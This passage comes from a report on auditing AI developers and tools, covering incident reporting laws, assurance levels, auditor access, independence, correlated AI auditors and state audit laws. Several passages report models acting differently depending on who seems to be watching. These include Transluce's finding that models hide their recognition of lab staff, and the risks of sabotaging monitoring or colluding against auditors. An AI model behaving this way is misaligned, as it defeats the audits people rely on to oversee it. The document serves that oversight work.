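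Arnold and Llerena favour broader reporting duties but accept that a badly designed duty can give companies a reason to do a less rigorous risk assessment or skip it. This happens when the duty depends on what the assessment finds and the law sets no minimum standard for it. They propose minimum requirements, confidentiality, and a simple first notice with details later. They also point out that companies that share information voluntarily face more scrutiny than those that stay silent.

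Some evidence from aviation suggests that mandatory reporting doesn't always make people less frank. In 2001 Denmark made reporting mandatory for air traffic controllers, but kept the reports confidential and protected those who made them from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Because Denmark changed several things at once, the figures don't show how much of the rise was due to the duty to report, and more reports don't necessarily mean safer flights.

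Fear only partly explains why incidents in medicine go unreported. The inspector general of the US health department estimated in 2012 that hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff often had not realised that they should report an event. A clearer definition of what to report might have fixed that, but stronger legal protection would not have.

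The new AI laws offer less protection than the Danish system did. All three states exempt incident reports from public records requests, but New York's law leaves existing legal rights and remedies in place, so a developer that reports an incident can still be sued over it. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report, which gives companies a reason to file but may not encourage them to write candidly beforehand.

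Mandatory reporting still seems better than leaving disclosure to companies, provided that the first notice is short and the definition is clear enough for an engineer to apply. Its effect on internal records will be easier to judge after the New York and Illinois laws have been in force for a while. Auditors can look for this effect by comparing each final log entry with the first messages that staff wrote about the incident, and by reading the log's edit history. If "lost control of the agent" became "service anomaly" after a legal review, the auditor should ask what new evidence justified the change.

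## Auditor access, independence and levels of assurance

An auditor can check an incident log against the first messages staff wrote about each incident only if the company provides those messages. If it provides only the finished log, the auditor can conclude less, however careful the work is. Readers of an audit report therefore need to know what the auditor saw, as well as who chose and paid the auditor.

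### Limited and reasonable assurance

With limited assurance, the auditor reports that nothing came to their attention to suggest that a claim is wrong. With reasonable assurance, the auditor gives an opinion that the claim is right in all important respects. Reasonable assurance takes more evidence but still falls short of certainty.

Suppose the employer claims that a recruiter reads every CV before rejecting the applicant. The auditor picks 20 of the month's rejections at random and finds a recruiter's dated note on each. If recruiters had skipped one CV in ten, the auditor would have about a 12% chance of drawing 20 clean cases (0.9²⁰). The finding supports a statement that "nothing came to our attention" but is too weak for a positive opinion. With 60 cases, the chance of a clean sample would drop below 0.2%.

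The two levels of assurance also differ in how the auditor collects and checks evidence. Even 300 clean cases would not justify a positive opinion if a manager had picked the files or recruiters could backdate their notes. An auditor aiming for reasonable assurance would draw the sample from the careers website's records, check when the notes were written and watch some recruiters at work. A single rejection without a review would contradict the claim at either level.

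The level of assurance describes the strength of the evidence, not the quality of the system, so an auditor can have reasonable assurance that a tool is bad.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) notes that an auditor needs a minimum level of access to provide reasonable assurance, and with less can offer only limited assurance.

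### Four levels for frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) for audits of the companies that develop the most capable models.

| Level | Duration | Access | What could still go undetected | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, some internal documents and key staff | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, hidden systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
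| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some internals of key systems, samples of logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment, secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full internals of every model, and authority to examine any system or decision | Collusion, sabotage of the monitoring itself, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
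| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks, inspections at short notice and several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, an auditor can find mistakes and carelessness but assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them. The standard for AAL-4 comes from the verification of arms control treaties, and audits at this level could one day support an agreement between countries that do not trust each other.

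In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. It said they might become possible in early and late 2027 respectively with significant investment, but called both dates uncertain. The levels are a reasoned ordering of audits based on practice in finance, aviation and arms control, not on measured detection rates.

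Lower-level audits are also prone to what the paper calls "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the whole. For example, an auditor might test a vendor's standard CV-screening tool when the employer uses a customised version, or test the right version with a different cut-off score from the employer's. The results would be correct for the setup tested but wouldn't show how the tool treats that employer's applicants.

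### Records for reasonable assurance

Gomez and colleagues list examples of the evidence an internal auditor at a frontier company would need for reasonable assurance at each stage of a model's life.

| Stage | Records | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Safety framework, unredacted board minutes, stated limits on acceptable risk | Look for a case in which the framework stopped or changed a release |
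| Data | Lineage records, privacy assessments, filtering logs | Trace a worrying output back to its source in the training data |
| Development | Saved copies of the model's weights, change logs, bias test reports | Confirm that the model tested for safety is the one the company released |
| Evaluation before release | Full reports of attempts to make the model misbehave, and results of tests for dangerous capabilities | Check that each fix addresses the cause and not just one prompt |
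| Monitoring after release | Logs of use and security events, incident reports | Investigate attacks that the safeguards blocked |

As with effective challenge at banks, if the safety framework has never stopped or changed a release, the auditor has no evidence yet that the framework can override a commercial decision.

Restricting access weakens some conclusions more than others. An auditor who sees only policies and organisation charts can assess only what the company intends. Descriptions of procedures are enough to judge a control's design, but judging how it operates requires interviews, incident records and other evidence of daily work. Checking claims about the model's behaviour usually requires technical material such as test results, logs or the model itself.

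### Whether deeper access gives better evidence

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access, in which an auditor can only submit inputs and read the outputs, is not enough for a rigorous audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite that conclusion with approval. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect a model's weights and internal calculations. The argument for deeper access has several premises, some stronger than others.

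Outside queries don't give an auditor enough evidence about a model's hidden abilities. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, it may be unable to help, or a safeguard may have stopped it. An auditor who can remove the safeguards or train the model further can tell which. Many claims about results can be checked without this access. For example, calculating the impact ratio of an employer's AI tool requires a complete log of its recommendations, and access to its weights would add nothing.

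The argument also assumes that the company shows the auditor genuine and complete material. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that white-box access doesn't help if the company could have altered what it shows. An auditor could have all of a model's weights and still be examining the wrong version.

Auditors also need to be able to use the access they are given. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. The comparison is exaggerated, since one document can refute a claim, but it is a fair warning about short audits, in which nobody has time to work out which files matter.

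An audit also relies on the system behaving the same way for the auditor as for everyone else. In August 2026 the AI research lab Transluce reported that frontier models behaved differently depending on who the user seemed to be. Their answers tended to be more cautious with employees of AI labs, though the effects were small on average. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, says this is no longer visible in newer models. Auditors with access to a model's reasoning may therefore still miss the problem.

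Auditors with deep access must remain free to criticise the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of internal risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because evaluators would come to see the staff as colleagues. Amodei would let companies redact proprietary or security-sensitive details, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable. Someone independent would have to check the redactions for this limit to have much effect.

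Auditors therefore need deeper access to support claims about hidden abilities and internal decisions, but that access doesn't guarantee good evidence. For the CV-screening tool, an auditor should ask for a complete log and the right to run the version in use before asking for the weights.

### Secrecy and security

Companies have good reasons to limit access. Thieves who obtained a frontier model's weights could run it without safeguards, and a detailed description of a company's defences would help people get around them. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that at least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen.

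Most of these risks concern how the auditor gets access, and established methods can reduce them. An auditor can work at the company's offices on a machine that has no internet connection and blocks copying. The company can show the most sensitive material to only one or two members of the audit team. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models under limits on time and the number of queries. OpenMined has software for tests in which neither side sees the other's secrets. It has tried the software with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in live use.

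The protection has to cover both the company and the auditor. If the company can watch the auditor's tests, it can train the next model to pass them. An auditor who isn't allowed to take copies away can't easily show a later reviewer what they saw, so the company should be required to preserve the material.

If a company still refuses, the auditor should name the missing evidence and lower the level of assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses without adequate justification. This seems reasonable for a vendor of CV-screening tools. The vendor can let an auditor run 385 CVs through its tool without revealing the code, so trade secrecy is a poor excuse for refusing the test.

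### METR's review of Anthropic

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and asked METR to review it. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on the company's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect the sensitive evidence behind them. Anthropic supplied written answers, gave interviews and completed a structured checklist. METR then judged where the evidence was strong and where it was limited.

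Most of this work was what auditors call inquiry, the weakest of the main audit procedures. Through inquiry, a reviewer can find gaps in an argument, unsupported assumptions and contradictions between answers, but cannot establish that a plausible answer is true. The work is closest to AAL-1, the level at which auditors take a company's statements largely at face value.

The review still gave readers more information than Anthropic's report alone would have. Specific written answers are easier to check later than general assurances, and METR's ratings show which answers most need checking. An auditor seeking reasonable assurance could start with the assumptions that matter most to the conclusion and ask for the logs or test results behind them.

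### How often to audit

Internal auditors typically examine high-risk areas once a year, moderate risks every one to two years and low risks every two to three. Gomez and colleagues compare four options for frontier companies:

| Frequency | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | Governance and stable controls | Findings may be out of date months before the next audit |
| Two to four times a year | The highest risks, or areas with a recent serious incident | Heavy demands on the staff who have to answer questions |
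| When a new risk appears, within six to eight weeks | Events that the audit plan did not foresee | Limited assurance, and disruption for staff already handling the problem |
| Continuously, by software | Logs, access controls and monitoring | High set-up costs, and somebody has to audit the software |

These options work best together. The employer could review ownership of the CV-screening tool once a year, test its accuracy after each major update and have software check every day that the log is complete. Repeating the whole audit every quarter would add little, and recruiters would soon tire of the interviews.

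### When a conclusion should expire

An audit can quickly become outdated, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and that the conclusion lapse automatically when any of them no longer holds.

A conclusion about the tool's accuracy might lapse after 12 months, or sooner if the vendor changes the model, its instructions or the cut-off score. It might also lapse if the share of applicants the tool recommends moves outside an agreed range, as it did when it rose from 30% to 40%. A finding about who can stop the tool could stand until that person leaves or the contract changes. A single expiry date for the whole report would probably be too late for the accuracy figure and too early for the ownership finding.

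Auditors have not agreed on how large a change to an AI system should trigger a new review. A vendor may delay repairs if every small one invalidates the audit's conclusion, but a vendor that decides which changes are important has a reason to call them all minor. The auditor should set the triggers in advance and, where possible, detect them from records that the vendor doesn't control.

### Three parts of independence

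Professional codes usually treat independence as a yes-or-no question about relationships and money. Ghanem and Al-Bander divide it into three parts and grade each from 0 to 3:

- Who controls the auditor. The grades run from self-review, through another team in the same reporting line and an outside firm that the auditee pays, to an auditor whom somebody else appoints and pays and who has enforceable rights of access.
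- Whether the auditor and the system share components. Many auditors now use AI agents to check records. An agent built on the same model as the system under audit may miss the same faults.
- Who could have altered the evidence, as in the evidence grades for logs.

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. Suppose the employer pays an outside firm (grade 2), which relies on the vendor's own logs (grade 1) and checks them with an agent that uses the same language model as the CV-screening tool (grade 0). The audit gets a 0, although many people would call it independent. If a person re-performed every check that the conclusion depends on, the grade for shared components would rise to 3 and the overall grade to 1.

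### Why more AI auditors may not help

An audit firm might try to solve the problem by running many agents and counting their votes. The number of independent opinions it gets is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of agents and r is the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, their misses are unrelated and ten agents count as ten. If r is 1, they all miss the same faults and ten count as one.

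The formula comes from survey sampling. If each agent misses a fault with probability p, the average of n agents' results has a variance of p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r) / n. For m independent agents, the variance would be p(1 − p) / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula.

At a correlation of 0.5, two agents count as 1.33 independent agents, ten as 1.82 and a hundred as 1.98. Each extra agent adds 1 to the top of the fraction and 0.5 to the bottom, so the result approaches but never reaches 2. The money for the hundredth agent would be better spent on one reviewer who tends to miss different things.

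Buying agents from several companies may not reduce the correlation between their errors enough. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families amounted to only about two independent votes, a correlation of about 0.44. People also make mistakes similar to one another's. Knight and Leveson found that 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Using a human reviewer reduces the overlap in errors with an AI system but probably does not remove it.

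Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent, using an audit team, a second agent and the provider's logs, would find 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure comes from a mathematical model, not a measurement. They assumed a 90% share of common failures for an auditor from the same model family, and a 60% chance that an internal team reports what it finds. Other values would give a different percentage, so 5.9% should not be quoted as the success rate of real audits. The model is set up so that the audit finds nothing in half of the classes of fault, whatever those two values are.

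### When the auditee pays

In most third-party audits of algorithms, the auditee chooses and pays the auditor. Banning fees that depend on the result helps but is not enough, since an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Auditors of frontier models also worry that a company they criticise may deny them access to its next model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* considers having auditors paid by insurers, large customers, a regulator-run fund, or an industry levy. Insurers are an attractive choice because they lose money if an auditor underestimates the risk. But there is little evidence on how well these arrangements work, and the paper recommends research rather than a particular payment arrangement.

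Other safeguards that can help in the meantime include public disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a ban on auditors selling consultancy to the companies they audit. Auditors in other fields often have to limit each client to 10% or 15% of their fees. A specialist in frontier AI might find that impossible because there are so few clients.

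Using internal auditors avoids some of the security problems, but they still have a conflict of interest, even if they report directly to the board. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The employer could do this on a small scale by having its audit department trace approvals and hiring an outside statistician to test the tool.

ISO/IEC 42006, the 2025 standard for certification bodies, sets impartiality requirements, but according to Ghanem and Al-Bander's comparison, it does not cover shared technical components or whether the auditee could have altered the evidence. A certification body could therefore meet the standard while using an agent built on the vendor's own model to read logs that the vendor can edit.

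### The 2026 state laws

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The text of the law (SB 315) from the Illinois General Assembly requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The audits start a year after the law's incident-reporting rules.

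The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the findings. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may forbid copying and insist on review at its own premises. The report must describe the methods, disclose conflicts of interest and include the lead auditor's signature. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

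These are strong access rights by current standards, but the law has gaps. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, which includes following a safety framework that the developer writes itself. A cautious company with a demanding framework could get a worse report than a careless one with a vague framework. The audit provisions also don't specify limited or reasonable assurance, so readers will have to compare the reports' methods sections. The framework and audit requirements take effect on the same day, so the first auditors may have little history to test unless the developer already follows a framework under California's law.

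California's SB 813 sets rules for AI auditors but does not require anybody to undergo an audit. Ramos reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on the same day as AB 1405, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that it became law on 9 September. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. These auditors may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under one of the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

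AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors. According to CalMatters' digest of the bill, the registry must open by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the bill covers. People will also be able to report an auditor's misconduct.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs a state commission to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend legislation, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

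The dates in these laws put the first mandatory audits in 2028, so 2027 will mostly be a year of preparation, although Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". Until California's registry opens, an employer hiring an auditor for its CV-screening tool will have to check the auditor's competence itself.

### Whether auditors can keep pace

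Gomez and colleagues cite a figure that frontier companies release a major model roughly every 110 days, so a four-month audit could end after the model it examined has a successor. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that the specialised organisations that evaluate frontier models probably employ only a few hundred people for this work. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs somebody to match every role in the development team, which would make the shortage worse. There is also no agreed standard for a rigorous audit.

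Much of what an auditor examines changes more slowly than the models. A company may use the same release procedure and incident team for several models in a row, and an auditor can check each time whether staff followed the rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes examining governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and leaving the fastest changes to automated monitoring. A developer could also delay a new model's release until the auditor has finished, or a law could require it to.

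This reply is much less convincing for claims about what the newest model can do, or whether it behaves differently during a test. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's work when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that sampling real use does not let auditors anticipate new problems. Auditors probably need both sampling and tests, but Steinhardt says the field doesn't know how to solve the problem of models that change their behavior depending on who is observing.

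The pace of updates is a smaller obstacle for an ordinary hiring tool. If the vendor releases a few major updates a year, the employer can repeat its accuracy test after each one. The employer is more likely to fall behind because nobody told it about an update than because updates come too often.
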